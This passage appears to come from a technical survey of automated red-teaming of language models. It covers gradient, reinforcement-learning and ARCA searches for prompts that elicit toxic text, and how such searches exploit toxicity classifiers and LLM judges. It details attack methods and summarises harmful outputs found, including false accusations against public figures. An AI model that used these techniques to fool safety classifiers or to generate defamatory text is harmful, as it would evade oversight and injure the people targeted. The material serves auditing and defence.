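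| Yun and colleagues | None | Four instruction-tuned models |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-2, and apparently Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B | Dolly-2-7B |

The two Llama models are probably base models, because Zheng and colleagues name them without the "chat" or "Instruct" label that marks the fine-tuned versions.

### Prompts that are themselves toxic

The plain classifier objective doesn't penalize toxic prompts, which are often the easiest way to get toxic output. In Perez and colleagues' study, the attacker that saw successful examples got offensive replies to 35% of its offensive questions and 6% of its harmless ones. An attacker rewarded for offensive replies will therefore tend to write offensive questions more often. As the researchers selected a smaller attacker's examples more strictly for success, the share of offensive replies rose from 5.4% to 13.4%, and the share of offensive questions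 rose from 6.8% to 36.1%.

Still, harmless questions led to 84% of the offensive replies found by the untrained attacker and 63% of those found by reinforcement learning with a penalty of 0.4. For questions written by people, the share was 26%. (Perez and colleagues attribute the figures behind the 63% to the run with a penalty of 0.3, but they match the totals only for 0.4.) An automated search can thus be better than people at finding harmless questions that draw offensive replies, provided someone separates them from the rest.

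Some designs make toxic prompts more likely. Lee and colleagues first fine-tuned their attacker on 3,003 toxic prompts from existing datasets, which helps with sparse rewards but starts the search from openly harmful prompts. Their classifier also scores the prompt and output together, so a hateful prompt might raise the score even if the continuation is mild.

Zheng and colleagues address the problem by giving no reward when the prompt contains a listed word, but a prompt can be harmful without one. In one of their published examples, the prompt names a senator and describes him as a convicted storage worker, and GPT-2 continues with a sexual crime. The prompt passes the word test because it contains no listed word, even though it makes a false accusation.

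## When the search fools the classifier

A search that maximizes a toxicity score finds prompts that lead to toxic text, but it also finds prompts that lead to harmless text with a high score. The second kind of result is called classifier exploitation.

Even without a search, a classifier can flag more harmless outputs than toxic ones. Suppose an auditor has 100,000 prompts, of which 100 lead to toxic text. The classifier flags 90% of toxic outputs (its recall) and 1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). That makes 90 toxic outputs and 999 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged outputs that are toxic, is 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%.

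Precision depends on how common toxic text is. If 3,700 of the 100,000 prompts led to toxic text, the same classifier would flag 3,330 toxic outputs and 963 harmless ones, for a precision of 78%. Precision is therefore lowest for models that rarely produce toxic text, which are also the models for which an auditor most needs a search.

### Why optimization does worse than random testing

A flagged output picked at random has an 8% chance of being toxic, but a search returns the outputs with the highest scores. Suppose the toxic outputs score up to 0.95 and most of the wrongly flagged ones score about 0.6, but one harmless fragment of web code scores 0.99. A search that finds the maximum returns the web code every time, so its precision is zero. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning would learn to write many variants of the prompt that produces this code.

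The false-positive rate can also rise during the search. Developers usually measure it on ordinary text, such as online comments, but a search can move to strings unlike anything in the classifier's training data. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek et al., 2026) reports that toxicity classifiers score gibberish at about 0.2 to 0.3. These scores are below the usual thresholds for toxicity, but if ordinary prompts score 0.02, gibberish gets roughly 10 to 15 times the reward. Training can then settle on gibberish before the attacker has found any toxic output.

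The search does not always exploit the classifier's mistakes. If toxic outputs are easy to reach and score higher than harmless outputs the classifier misjudges, the search will find the toxic ones first. An auditor can only learn which kind the search found by checking the outputs with something other than the score that the search maximized.

### Sending the gradient through the classifier

The clearest measurements come from a method that optimizes the classifier's score directly. In the previous section's methods, sampling the output blocked the gradient, so the attacker had to learn by trial and error, using the score as a reward. *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* (Wichers, Denison and Beirami, 2024) removes this obstacle by approximating the sampling step with Gumbel-softmax.

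To draw a token at random, a program can take the log-probability of every token, add a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each, and choose the token with the largest sum. Choosing the largest is the step that has no useful gradient. Gumbel-softmax instead gives every token i a weight:

wᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ) / τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ) / τ)

Here pᵢ is the token's probability, gᵢ is its random number, and the temperature τ controls how closely the result resembles a single token. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their random numbers are 0.1, 1.2 and −0.4. The sums log pᵢ + gᵢ are −0.59, 0.00 and −2.01, so ordinary sampling would choose the second token, which has the largest sum. With τ = 1, the weights are 0.33, 0.59 and 0.08. With τ = 0.1, they are 0.003, 0.997 and almost zero, which is close to choosing only the second token.

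The language model then receives a weighted average of the token embeddings in place of one token's embedding. Since the weights change smoothly with the probabilities, a gradient can pass through them. Gradient-Based Red Teaming repeats these steps:

1. Draw a blended prompt from a table of token probabilities, as the reversal algorithm GBDA does.
2. Let the language model produce an output one blended token at a time, feeding each one back in.
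3. Give the blended prompt and output to a safety classifier, which returns the probability that the output is safe.
4. Compute the gradient of that probability back through the classifier, the output and the language model to the table, and adjust the table to lower it.

At the end, the most probable tokens at each position form the prompt. The method requires the weights of both the language model and the classifier. The classifier must also accept the model's blended tokens, so in practice the two need the same vocabulary.

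Wichers and colleagues tested the method on a 2-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, and built the classifier from a model of the same size. The search used six prompt tokens and four output tokens. Each of its 200 runs began from a different random start and produced one prompt. For the final test, LaMDA generated 15 tokens after each prompt using greedy decoding.

### How many of the finds held up

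Wichers and colleagues expected some overfitting to the classifier used in the search, so they also scored the outputs with a separate 8-billion-parameter classifier. It was trained on crowd workers' safety ratings and was over 90% accurate on validation data. They counted an output as unsafe only if its unsafe score was above 0.9, and they counted repeated prompts once. The last column below uses Perspective, applied only to the output, with a threshold of 0.5.

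| Source of prompts | Search classifier, prompt and output | Independent classifier, prompt and output | Independent classifier, output only | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain method | 71% | 33% | 12% | 14% |
| With a realism term | 94% | 86% | 62% | 61% |
| Response-only method | 24% | 42% | 57% | 21% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10% | 11% | 12% | 12% |
| Toxic prompts written by people | 1% | 3% | 4% | 8% |

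An auditor relying on the search classifier would have reported a 71% success rate for the plain method. With the independent classifier, the rate falls to 33%, so more than half of the apparent successes depended on the search classifier's errors. Some of the replies were clearly harmless, such as a fragment of web code.

The fall from 33% to 12% has a different cause, since the same classifier scored the same outputs both times. Wichers and colleagues explain that the classifier receives the prompt as context so that it can detect problems such as a reply agreeing with a racist statement. But a toxic prompt can also make it rate a harmless reply as unsafe. The search controls the prompt directly and the reply only through the language model, so making the prompt more toxic can be an easier way to raise the score than eliciting an unsafe reply.

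The 12% may understate the true rate. A classifier given only the output can't identify "yes, exactly" as agreement with a racist statement, so it may miss some harmful replies that the 33% includes.

The realism term rewards prompts to which the language model assigns high probability. With it, the rates were 94%, 86% and 62%. Wichers and colleagues think the term helped by making the prompts more varied, since duplicates didn't add to the count. The prompts also became more toxic, with an average Perspective score of 0.89 compared with 0.73 for the plain method. The 62% is therefore better evidence that LaMDA produces unsafe text after toxic prompts than that it does so after harmless ones.

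### Hiding the prompt from the classifier

The response-only method gave the classifier the word "Hi" in place of the actual prompt, so the prompt could raise the score only by changing the output. Average toxicity fell to 0.40. When the independent classifier saw only the output, it rated 57% of the outputs unsafe, compared with 12% for the plain method.

Wichers and colleagues also note that this method did better on the independent classifier than on the search classifier, at 42% against 24%, and conclude that it overfitted the least. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because they got the 24% by giving the search classifier both the prompt and the output, while the search had maximized its score for the output alone. The table doesn't include that output-only score.

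Perspective rated only 21% of the response-only outputs toxic. Part of the gap comes from different definitions, since many outputs were about politics and the safety classifier treated opinions about political parties as unsafe. Prompt and output length also mattered. With nine prompt tokens and six output tokens, the independent classifier's two rates and Perspective's were all 84% or 85%.

Language is another possible source of error. About two thirds of the response-only outputs were in German, while the classifier's training data was mainly English. Wichers and colleagues suspect that their searches found German prompts because the classifier sometimes rated harmless German replies as unsafe. They translated outputs into English before the final scoring, which lowered the success rate of another variant from 24% to 19%. Removing German tokens from the vocabulary in some runs raised the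 realism method's output-only rate from 44% to 62%, but lowered the response-only method's from 57% to 40%. The table above uses the better version of each method, so it slightly overstates how well both perform.

Hiding the prompt also didn't help on a version of LaMDA trained to give safer replies. When the independent classifier saw only the output, the plain method succeeded with 20% of its prompts and the response-only method with 3%. The plain method had got the model to write an antisemitic slur that consists of punctuation marks around a name. The independent classifier didn't recognize this slur, so Wichers and colleagues used a separate rule to count it as unsafe. Without that rule, a real success would have looked like classifier exploitation.

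Reinforcement learning had a low success rate, but it stayed between 10% and 12% whichever classifier did the scoring. Its prompts were coherent and had an average toxicity of only 0.06. This is probably because the attacker started from a language model and was penalized for moving away from it, which left it less free to write the strange or abusive prompts that cause classifier errors. The comparison is rough because there were only about 20 successes among 200 prompts.

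Two of the authors rated 50 prompts from each method for coherence and toxicity, but they didn't rate the replies. All of these success rates therefore depend on classifiers, except the one for the slur, which depends on a rule.

### Exploitation in other searches

Jones and colleagues' search on GPT-2 and GPT-J returned prompts and outputs that fooled neural toxicity classifiers without showing the behavior they were looking for. They therefore left such classifiers out of their objective and used a score that adds up the toxicity of individual tokens. They don't report how often the search fooled the classifiers.

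They also argue that false positives do less damage in an audit than in a filter. A filter that blocks harmless text affects users directly, and they cite earlier work showing that it can affect some groups more than others. In an audit, a false positive only wastes time, as long as the search also finds real problems. But when the search heavily exploits the classifier, it returns false positives instead of real problems.

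Lee and colleagues show that the choice of classifier can determine whether a search works. In an appendix, they trained their GFlowNet attacker against the chat model Llama-2-7b-chat, using a hate-speech classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification. The attacker learned to request violence against invented groups. The chat model politely refused, but the classifier gave the four published examples scores of 0.72 to 0.96. Llama Guard, a classifier designed to judge conversations with chatbots, gave the same exchanges scores of 0.00 to 0.02. Attackers trained with PPO and REINFORCE also exploited the RoBERTa classifier, so the problem wasn't specific to GFlowNets.

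When Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard as the reward instead, the attacker found prompts that did lead to harmful replies. For GPT-2, they kept the RoBERTa classifier, both to train the attacker and to count its successes. This particular mistake is less likely there because GPT-2 has no training to refuse. But the classifier also saw the prompt, so the GPT-2 success rates would be more convincing if a second classifier had scored the outputs alone.

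Kwon and colleagues used a fluency filter to try to stop the search from exploiting the reward with gibberish. The filter takes the k least likely tokens in the prompt, averages their log-probabilities under a reference language model, and sets the reward to zero if the average is below a threshold. Like He and Glass's minimum-hit criterion, it catches odd words that an average over the whole text would hide.

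The filter examines only the prompt. It can't prevent the mistake that Lee and colleagues found, in which readable prompts led to readable refusals.

### What agreement between classifiers proves

Hong and colleagues checked whether their searches had merely exploited the RoBERTa hate-speech classifier that supplied the reward. They rescored the replies of an instruction-tuned model, Dolly-v2-7B, with two other toxicity classifiers. The new scores had correlations of 0.95 and 0.92 with the original ones, and they concluded that the searches had not overfitted to the RoBERTa classifier.

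A high correlation doesn't mean that two classifiers flag the same outputs. If one classifier always gave exactly half the score of the other, the correlation would be 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 the first would flag almost nothing. A comparison of yes-or-no decisions is more useful here, and Hong and colleagues made one with GPT-4, using 3,000 replies from each method:

| | RoBERTa: not toxic | RoBERTa: toxic |
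|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: not toxic | 52.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4: toxic | 3.6% | 23.6% |

GPT-4 and the reward classifier agreed on about 76% of the replies. But an auditor cares most about the replies that the classifier called toxic, and GPT-4 agreed with only 53% of those (23.6 out of 44.5). Hong and colleagues report a precision of 71% and a recall of 94%, but in the table, 71% is the recall for harmless replies and 94% is the precision. For toxic replies, the precision is 53% and the recall is 87%. GPT-4 disagreed this often even though its instructions defined toxicity broadly, as anything that could make anyone uncomfortable.

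Agreement between two classifiers is good evidence of toxicity only if they make different mistakes. In the example with 100,000 prompts, suppose the auditor adds a second classifier with the same 90% recall and 1% false-positive rate, and counts only outputs that both flag. If their errors are independent, 81 toxic outputs and about 10 harmless ones remain, so precision rises from 8% to 89%. If the second classifier repeats half of the first one's false positives, about 500 harmless outputs remain and precision is 14%. If it repeats all of the first one's decisions, precision stays at 8%.

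Classifiers can share mistakes because they learned from the same data, or because different datasets contain the same pattern. For example, names of minority groups often appear in abusive comments, so a classifier can learn to treat the names themselves as a sign of toxicity. A search would then reward prompts that make a model mention these groups, and an auditor who saw only the scores might wrongly report that the model is hostile toward those groups.

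Some of Hong and colleagues' published results look like mistakes of this kind. One reply that the RoBERTa classifier scored above 0.5 describes foreigners as typically more educated and more widely skilled. Another states an anatomical difference between men and women. Other replies in the same list are clearly offensive, so the search also found real toxicity.

The results for Llama-2-7b-chat are more doubtful. Hong and colleagues report 196 prompts that led it to toxic replies, this time according to one of the two classifiers whose scores had correlated well with the RoBERTa classifier's. But most of the published replies are polite and confused. The model wrote that cats can't be friends with humans in a reply that scored 0.99, and that college football isn't a valid sport in one that scored 0.51.

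Sixteen people tried to provoke the same model, and none of their 100 attempts led to a score above 0.5. Hong and colleagues see this as evidence that automated search can find failures people overlook. The search may instead have succeeded because it could find questions about cats, while the people were trying to elicit real abuse.

### Language models as judges

Many recent audits replace the toxicity classifier with a judge, a language model that labels outputs as harmful or not. Judges can apply detailed definitions and take context into account, but searches can exploit their errors too.

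*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels for 6,642 outputs from safety-trained models. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Changing the threshold didn't help much. For one judge on one model's outputs, a measure of how well the judge separates harmful from harmless outputs ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

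These figures probably understate the judges' accuracy on typical outputs. People labeled only outputs that another judge had already flagged, which excluded most of the obvious refusals. For an auditor, though, flagged outputs are the ones that matter, since they are what a search returns. By the study's counts, people considered 1,437 of them harmful, or about 22%. (The study prints 78% beside this number and 22% beside the 5,205 harmless outputs, apparently by mistake.)

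The study also followed several searches from start to finish, and human ratings of harm stayed roughly level throughout. In one comparison, the method with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for the judge's precision. This method generated many outputs and kept the one the judge scored as most likely to be harmful.

Adding more judges didn't solve the problem. For some types of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. The accuracy of three of the judges fell from 51–59% to 17–30% on outputs that all the other judges had mislabeled. If their mistakes had been independent, their accuracy would have stayed about the same.

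A flawed judge can still guide a search toward text that is actually harmful. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) describes a method that optimizes a judge's score. Human labels showed that the method's success rates were inflated, but the corrected rates were still clearly higher than those of the same method without the optimization.

The correction uses the precision p, estimated from human labels, and the number K of flagged outputs for a request. The chance that at least one of them is harmful is

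1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

If the classifier's precision is 30%, one flagged output has a 30% chance of being a real find, and five have an 83% chance of including at least one. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) applied a similar correction after two people had labeled 400 flagged outputs. False positives often affected the results of repeated sampling less than those of sampling a single output, because most runs with repeated sampling produced several flagged outputs.

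The formula assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent, but after a search they often aren't. If an attacker has learned one trick, its five flagged outputs may be near-copies that all trigger the same mistake, and the chance of a real find is then still about 30%. An auditor should therefore group similar outputs before applying the correction.

A more capable judge isn't necessarily harder to fool. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that strong general-purpose models often marked trivial strings as correct answers to questions. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) tested safety filters for financial services and found that a strong model judge sometimes counted an attack as successful when no violation had occurred.

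Judges also miss harmful text. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of the outputs could raise a judge's miss rate on harmful outputs by up to 24 percentage points. When a judge misses harmful text during a search, it gives the text a low score, so the search discards it and the auditor never sees it.

### Checking the results

The easiest check is to rescore the results with a classifier that the search didn't use. This catches mistakes specific to the search classifier, which accounted for the fall from 71% to 33% in Gradient-Based Red Teaming. It works best if the second classifier has different training data and a different underlying model. The auditor should also save it for the end, because choosing between search settings by its score would make it part of the search and favor settings that happen to exploit it.

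Scoring the output without the prompt catches cases where the prompt alone causes a high score. It can miss replies that are harmful only in context, so the auditor should report the rates with and without the prompt. The auditor can also keep the prompt and replace the output with a neutral sentence. If the score stays high, the output isn't the reason. A similar substitution can reveal bias. If replacing the name of one group with another makes the score drop sharply, the classifier may be reacting to the name.

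Neither check catches a mistake that every available classifier makes, so people need to read some of the outputs. A random sample of the flagged outputs gives an estimate of the precision. If 30 out of 100 are toxic, the precision is about 30%, with a margin of error of nine percentage points. Readers shouldn't see the scores, which could influence their judgment, and the auditor should mix in some unflagged outputs.

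Finding what the classifier missed requires reading those unflagged outputs, but a small random sample is unlikely to include any toxic ones, because they are so rare (10 in 98,911 in the example at the start of this section). Reading outputs that scored just below the threshold will usually turn up more, but it can't find abuse that the classifier scored near zero.

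## Searching for the prompt and the output together

With a fixed-target objective, the auditor writes the harmful text before the search. With a classifier objective, the model writes it during the search. Jones and colleagues instead let the search write it. Their algorithm, ARCA, starts from a random prompt x and a random output o, then changes the tokens of both to maximize

φ(x, o) + λ log p(o | x).

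The auditor designs φ to give high scores to the kind of pair they want to find. To look for unexpected insults, they can define φ as the sum of a score for how harmless the prompt is and a score for how toxic the output is. To look for an unhelpful change of language, they can add a score for French in the prompt to a score for English in the output. They can also impose fixed requirements, such as a prompt that begins with a particular person's name.

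The search stops when greedy decoding from x produces o and φ is above a threshold the auditor has chosen, or when it runs out of rounds.

### Why the search changes the output

Under greedy decoding, the auditor could search over prompts alone and apply φ to the model's output. But nearly all prompts lead to harmless text. Changing one prompt token usually swaps one harmless output for another, so φ barely changes and can't guide the search.

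If the search can edit the output, it can put an insult there immediately. The pair then has a good φ and a very low log p(o | x), but the log-probability can improve gradually. For example, a new prompt token might raise the insult's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, which is progress even though greedy decoding still produces something else. Jones and colleagues consider this especially important for rare behaviors.

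ARCA can also switch to a different insult when no prompt token makes the current one likely. Suppose no prompt token raises the current insult's probability above one in a million, but changing one output token gives a different insult with a probability of 0.2. ARCA can switch to the second insult, whereas a fixed-target search would have to keep optimizing the prompt for the first.

The weight λ sets how much the output's log-probability counts relative to φ. Suppose pair A has a φ of −0.2 and a log-probability of −12, and pair B has a φ of −2 and a log-probability of −1. With λ = 0.1, A scores −1.4 and B scores −2.1, so the search ranks A higher, even though the model would produce its output only about six times in a million. With λ = 1, A scores −12.2 and B scores −3, so the search ranks B higher.

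If λ is too low, the search returns insults that the model would hardly ever write. If it is too high, the search returns harmless pairs that the model does produce, such as the two halves of a common phrase. Jones and colleagues don't list λ among ARCA's settings, so anyone repeating the audit has to tune it. A simple way is to count the failed runs by type of output. Many outputs that the model doesn't produce suggest raising λ, and many that it produces but that aren't toxic suggest lowering it.

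### The probability that the gradient leaves out

ARCA chooses a new token by ranking the whole vocabulary with a fast estimate and testing the top 32. Earlier searches made this estimate with a gradient, which works for prompt tokens but leaves out something important for output tokens.

Suppose the search puts token v at position i of the output. By the chain rule, log p(o | x) is then the sum of three parts:

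1. log p(o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁ | x), the log-probability of the tokens before v
2. log p(v | x, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁), the log-probability of v itself
3. log p(oᵢ₊₁, …, oₙ | x, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁, v), the log-probability of the tokens after v

The first part is the same for every v, so only the other two affect the ranking. But a language model uses the embedding of v only to predict later tokens, so the gradient with respect to that embedding measures how v affects the probability of those tokens, not the probability of v itself. No token follows the last output position, so the gradient of log p(o | x) there is exactly zero. The ranking at that position depends on φ alone, and the top candidates may be very toxic tokens that make no sense after the prompt.

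ARCA computes the missing part exactly. One forward pass on the prompt and the output tokens before position i gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary at that position. For the tokens after v, ARCA uses the same averaged gradients as in reversal. If the search can compute φ exactly for every v, the ranking score is

φ(v) + λ log p(v | x, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁) + λ (e_v · ḡ),

where φ(v) is the value of φ with v in place, e_v is the embedding of v and ḡ is the average gradient of the third part. For a φ that is too expensive to compute for the whole vocabulary, ARCA includes it in the averaged gradient.

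Prompt tokens don't need the extra term because the model doesn't generate them.

Jones and colleagues' pseudocode for ARCA adds the probability of v, but their derivation adds λ times its logarithm. The difference matters because probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a million differ by only about 0.01, while their natural logarithms differ by about 9.2. An auditor who reimplements ARCA should follow the derivation.

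### One update with four words

Here is an invented example with a vocabulary of four words: "old", "dirty", "rat" and "pig". The prompt is "old", the output is currently "old rat", and the search is replacing the first output word. λ is 1, and the search tests the two best candidates.

A classifier gives the four words toxicity probabilities of 0.005, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7. The model's probabilities for them after the prompt are 0.30, 0.60, 0.06 and 0.04. Their embeddings are single numbers, −0.9, −0.6, −0.8 and −0.85. The average gradient is 2, so each word's estimated effect on the next word is twice its embedding. The toxicity of the prompt and of the second output word is the same for all candidates, so we can leave it out.

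| Candidate | Log toxicity | Log probability of the word itself | Estimated effect on the next word | Total without the word's own probability | Full total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | −5.30 | −1.20 | −1.80 | −7.10 | −8.30 |
| dirty | −1.20 | −0.51 | −1.20 | −2.40 | −2.91 |
| rat | −0.51 | −2.81 | −1.60 | −2.11 | −4.92 |
| pig | −0.36 | −3.22 | −1.70 | −2.06 | −5.28 |

When the search leaves out the word's own probability, the best two candidates are "pig" and "rat". It then computes the true objective for both. If the model gives the second word, "rat", a probability of 0.1 after either of them, the results are −5.88 for "pig" and −5.62 for "rat". The output becomes "rat rat", which the model would produce about six times in a thousand.

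With the full total, the best two words are "dirty" and "rat". If "rat" has a probability of 0.6 after "old dirty", the true objective for "dirty" is −1.20 − 0.51 − 0.51 = −2.22, which is higher than −5.62. The output becomes "dirty rat", with a probability of 0.36. Each word has a probability above one half at its step, so greedy decoding from "old" produces this output.

The true objective would have favored "dirty" in the first case too, but the search never tested it. The 32 candidates are fewer than one in 1,500 of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, so a good token can easily be left out.

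### Scoring toxicity one token at a time

Jones and colleagues left neural classifiers out of φ because the search fooled them. They still used one to build a simpler score. Let t(v) be the probability of toxicity that the classifier gives to token v on its own. The score is then

φ(x, o) = log(1 − t(x₁)) + … + log(1 − t(xₘ)) + log t(o₁) + … + log t(oₙ).

Scoring each token in the vocabulary once, before the search, turns φ into a table that takes almost no compute to look up. The table is also harder to exploit because it scores each token separately, while a classifier that reads a whole text can wrongly flag a strange combination of harmless tokens. The table's remaining mistakes are all in its 50,257 entries, which an auditor can sort and correct before the search starts.

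Because the objective adds up the logarithms of token toxicities, a single harmless word lowers an output's score sharply. An output with token toxicities of 0.95 and 0.001 scores −6.96, while one with 0.4 and 0.4 scores −1.83. The search therefore ranks the second higher, although only the first contains a clearly toxic word. This steers the search toward strings of rude words and away from ordinary sentences, which need words like "is" and "the".

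The penalty on the prompt is much weaker. A prompt token with a toxicity of 0.3 lowers φ by 0.36, while raising an output token's toxicity from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 1.61. The search will therefore accept a somewhat offensive prompt if it makes the output more toxic. An auditor can prevent this by excluding from the prompt every token above a chosen toxicity.

The score can't detect harm that comes from the meaning of a whole sentence. "Go back to where you came from" can be hostile, but none of its words is rude. The score also wrongly treats "kill" as harmful when the rest of the sentence is about a computer process.

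Tokenization also causes errors. If GPT-2 splits a slur into fragments, each one may look harmless. A harmless fragment can also look like the end of an obscenity.

### Harmless prompts with toxic outputs

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues looked for harmless prompts that make GPT-2 or GPT-J produce toxic text. A pair counted as a success if it met three conditions:

- Greedy decoding from the prompt produced the output.
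- Every prompt token had a toxicity below 0.01.
- At least one output token had a toxicity above 0.5.

ARCA reliably found pairs on both models, whether the prompt was one token shorter than the output, the same length or one token longer. AutoPrompt found no pairs in any of these settings.

According to the paper's text, each algorithm ran five times, but the chart's caption gives 200 restarts. If AutoPrompt failed 200 times in one setting, its true success rate there is probably below 1.5%, but if it failed five times, the rate could be as high as 45%. The chart for the language experiment also reports 200 restarts, so 200 is more likely to be correct. ARCA's advantage is clear either way, because AutoPrompt failed at every length on both models.

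Jones and colleagues attribute this advantage to the exact probability term, and the reversal results support that explanation. In the reversal experiments, AutoPrompt lacked only the averaged gradients and still succeeded about half as often as ARCA on three-token targets, so its drop to zero in the joint search is probably due mostly to the missing probability term. Running ARCA with and without that term would test this more directly.

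As in reversal, the success rate measures how often a run finds a pair, not how often GPT-2 writes toxic text after harmless prompts. Jones and colleagues say that ARCA needs far less computation than Perez and colleagues' method of training an attacker with reinforcement learning, but they don't compare the two methods on the same task. None of ARCA's runs took more than a minute, so 200 restarts take less than three and a half hours on one graphics card.

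### Accusations against public figures

Jones and colleagues searched for statements about particular people by fixing the start of the prompt as a name followed by "is a" or "has a". They used six names, including two US presidents and a tennis player, and tried weights of 0, 0.3 and 0.6 for the perplexity term. They report finding hundreds of prompts from which GPT-2 generates toxic statements about celebrities. The outputs in the published examples include accusations of sexual crimes or killing, sexual descriptions of people, and claims that they are racist. GPT-3 produced a similar accusation or insult when given two of the prompts from these examples.

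These results show that the main strength of joint search is its ability to find specific false accusations that an auditor would be unlikely to list in advance, along with prompts that lead to them and that few people would think of.

They are less surprising on a closer look, however. The appendix has 38 more examples, and 11 of the prompts include the word "underage". GPT-2 follows that word with nearly the same accusation for several politicians and for Albert Einstein, so the accusation seems to depend more on the word than on the person. An auditor should try other names in the same prompt before reporting that a model is hostile toward someone. The prompt isn't entirely harmless either, since calling a person "a suspected underage" something already hints at a crime, even if each word passes the test alone.

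At least five of the 38 outputs aren't toxic. One prompt about quantum physics leads to "black hole", and others lead to "metal body" and "bull elephant". Another ends in "Tru", which GPT-2 continues with "cker bag", making "trucker bag". The classifier may have scored "cker" as toxic because several obscenities end that way. It may have scored "black" as toxic because the word often appears in abusive comments about race.

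### From French or German to English

In the language experiment, Jones and colleagues used the same design to search for French or German prompts that GPT-2 continues in English. They replaced the toxicity scores with scores from FastText, a program that estimates which of 176 languages a text is in, and applied it to each token separately. A pair counted as a success if the prompt tokens averaged above 0.5 for French or German and the output tokens averaged above 0.5 for English. They excluded punctuation because its language scores were unreliable.

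ARCA found some pairs at every length, and AutoPrompt found none. ARCA failed more often here than on the toxicity task. Jones and colleagues suggest that prompts that switch languages are harder to find.

The published pairs are weak evidence of language switching. Many of the "French" prompts consist of words that are also English, such as "chef", "tenant", "latitude" and "affluent". GPT-2 continues "chef chef" with "at the restaurant", which is a normal continuation of two English words. Other prompts are the beginnings of English words. "Trop" means "too much" in French, but GPT-2 continues it with "ical cycl", the middle of "tropical cyclone". It continues the French word "dont" with "know what", as if it were "don't" without the apostrophe.

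The search exploited the language score much as other searches exploit toxicity classifiers. A score for single tokens can't identify the language of a token that two languages share, and the search objective favors shared tokens because they make English output more likely. GPT-2 was also trained almost entirely on English text, so English continuations aren't very unlikely even after real French. An auditor could exclude tokens that are common in both languages and have a French speaker read the remaining prompts.

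*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of unexpected behavior in recent chat models by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, includes a clearer case. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when an English prompt asked it to analyze whether to throw one person off an overcrowded lifeboat. Both the prompt and the response are ordinary, fluent text, so readers can recognize the change of language without a token score.

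### Later joint searches

ARCA fixes the number of prompt and output tokens before it starts, and its outputs are only a few tokens long. It can't find a reply that turns abusive in its third sentence, or an insult that appears in one sample out of twenty but not under greedy decoding. Many of its prompts are also unnatural. Jones and colleagues list flexible lengths, more natural prompts and audits without access to the weights as open problems. Better optimizers, such as the one by Skapars and colleagues, may also help.

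Later researchers have mostly worked with chat models, but some of their changes to the objective would also suit base models. One is to replace the word-level score with a judgment of the whole response. In *WeirdChat*, a language model decides whether a response shows a behavior by answering a list of yes-or-no questions about it. This can detect harm that depends on the meaning of a sentence, but a search can exploit gaps in the questions. An early version of the questions for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as a match. Chowdhury and colleagues had people label what the searches found and revised the questions until the automatic labels consistently matched the human ones. They then sampled many responses to each kind of prompt to estimate how often the behavior occurs, which ARCA's greedy criterion does not measure, and found rates from 1% to nearly 100%.

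*BLOOM-WILT* (2026) is closer to the joint objective because it changes both the prompt and the output. One component rewrites the auditor's messages, and the other shifts the target model's next-token probabilities toward those the same model gives when prompted to show the behavior being elicited. Like ARCA, the method can therefore reach harmful outputs that the target wouldn't produce by itself. It needs access to the target's next-token probabilities but not its weights. It beat the unmodified auditing tool, BLOOM, in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behavior. With Qwen3.5-4B, it raised the share of outputs encouraging self-harm from 51% to 100%.

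The method changed how the model chose its words, so the 100% figure doesn't measure how often the model encourages self-harm in normal use. The outputs were at least as probable under the unmodified model as those BLOOM found, which is a more useful result. Checking this has the same purpose as the λ log p(o | x) term.

Transluce's propensity bound also separates the choice of output from the target model. A second model, called the proposal, generates outputs likely to show the behavior, and the search rewards prompts that make those outputs more probable under the target. According to the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, this gives a smoother reward when the behavior is too rare to appear in ordinary samples. Suppose the proposal generates an insult with a toxicity score of 0.9, and the target gives it a probability of 0.001. The prompt's expected score is then at least 0.0009,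 even if a hundred samples from the target contain no insult. Transluce's profile in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* says the lab used the bound to train models that generate realistic prompts in ordinary language, which ARCA rarely finds.

Another approach uses a model that learned prompts and responses together. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can't directly write a prompt for a given response. Diffusion language models can fill in missing text anywhere, so an auditor can supply the response and let the model fill in the prompt. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) uses this method instead of a token-by-token search and finds varied prompts with low perplexity. But the pairs come from the diffusion model, so an auditor still has to test each prompt on the model under audit.

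All of these methods look for good examples, but the highest-scoring pair may not be typical. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, propose drawing samples instead. If S is the set of texts that show a behavior, they want each text in S to appear as often as it would if one kept sampling from the model and threw away everything outside S. They point out that a text can include the prompt if another model simulates users. For a pair in S, the probability is then

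p(x, o | S) = p(x) p(o | x) / p(S).

The logarithm of this is log p(x) + log p(o | x) minus a constant, which closely resembles the joint objective with λ = 1 and a term for natural prompts. However, sampling from this distribution gives different results from maximizing the objective. Suppose S contains one pair with a probability of 0.001 and 1,000 others with 0.0001 each. A search for the maximum always returns the first pair, while sampling returns it only about 1% of the time.

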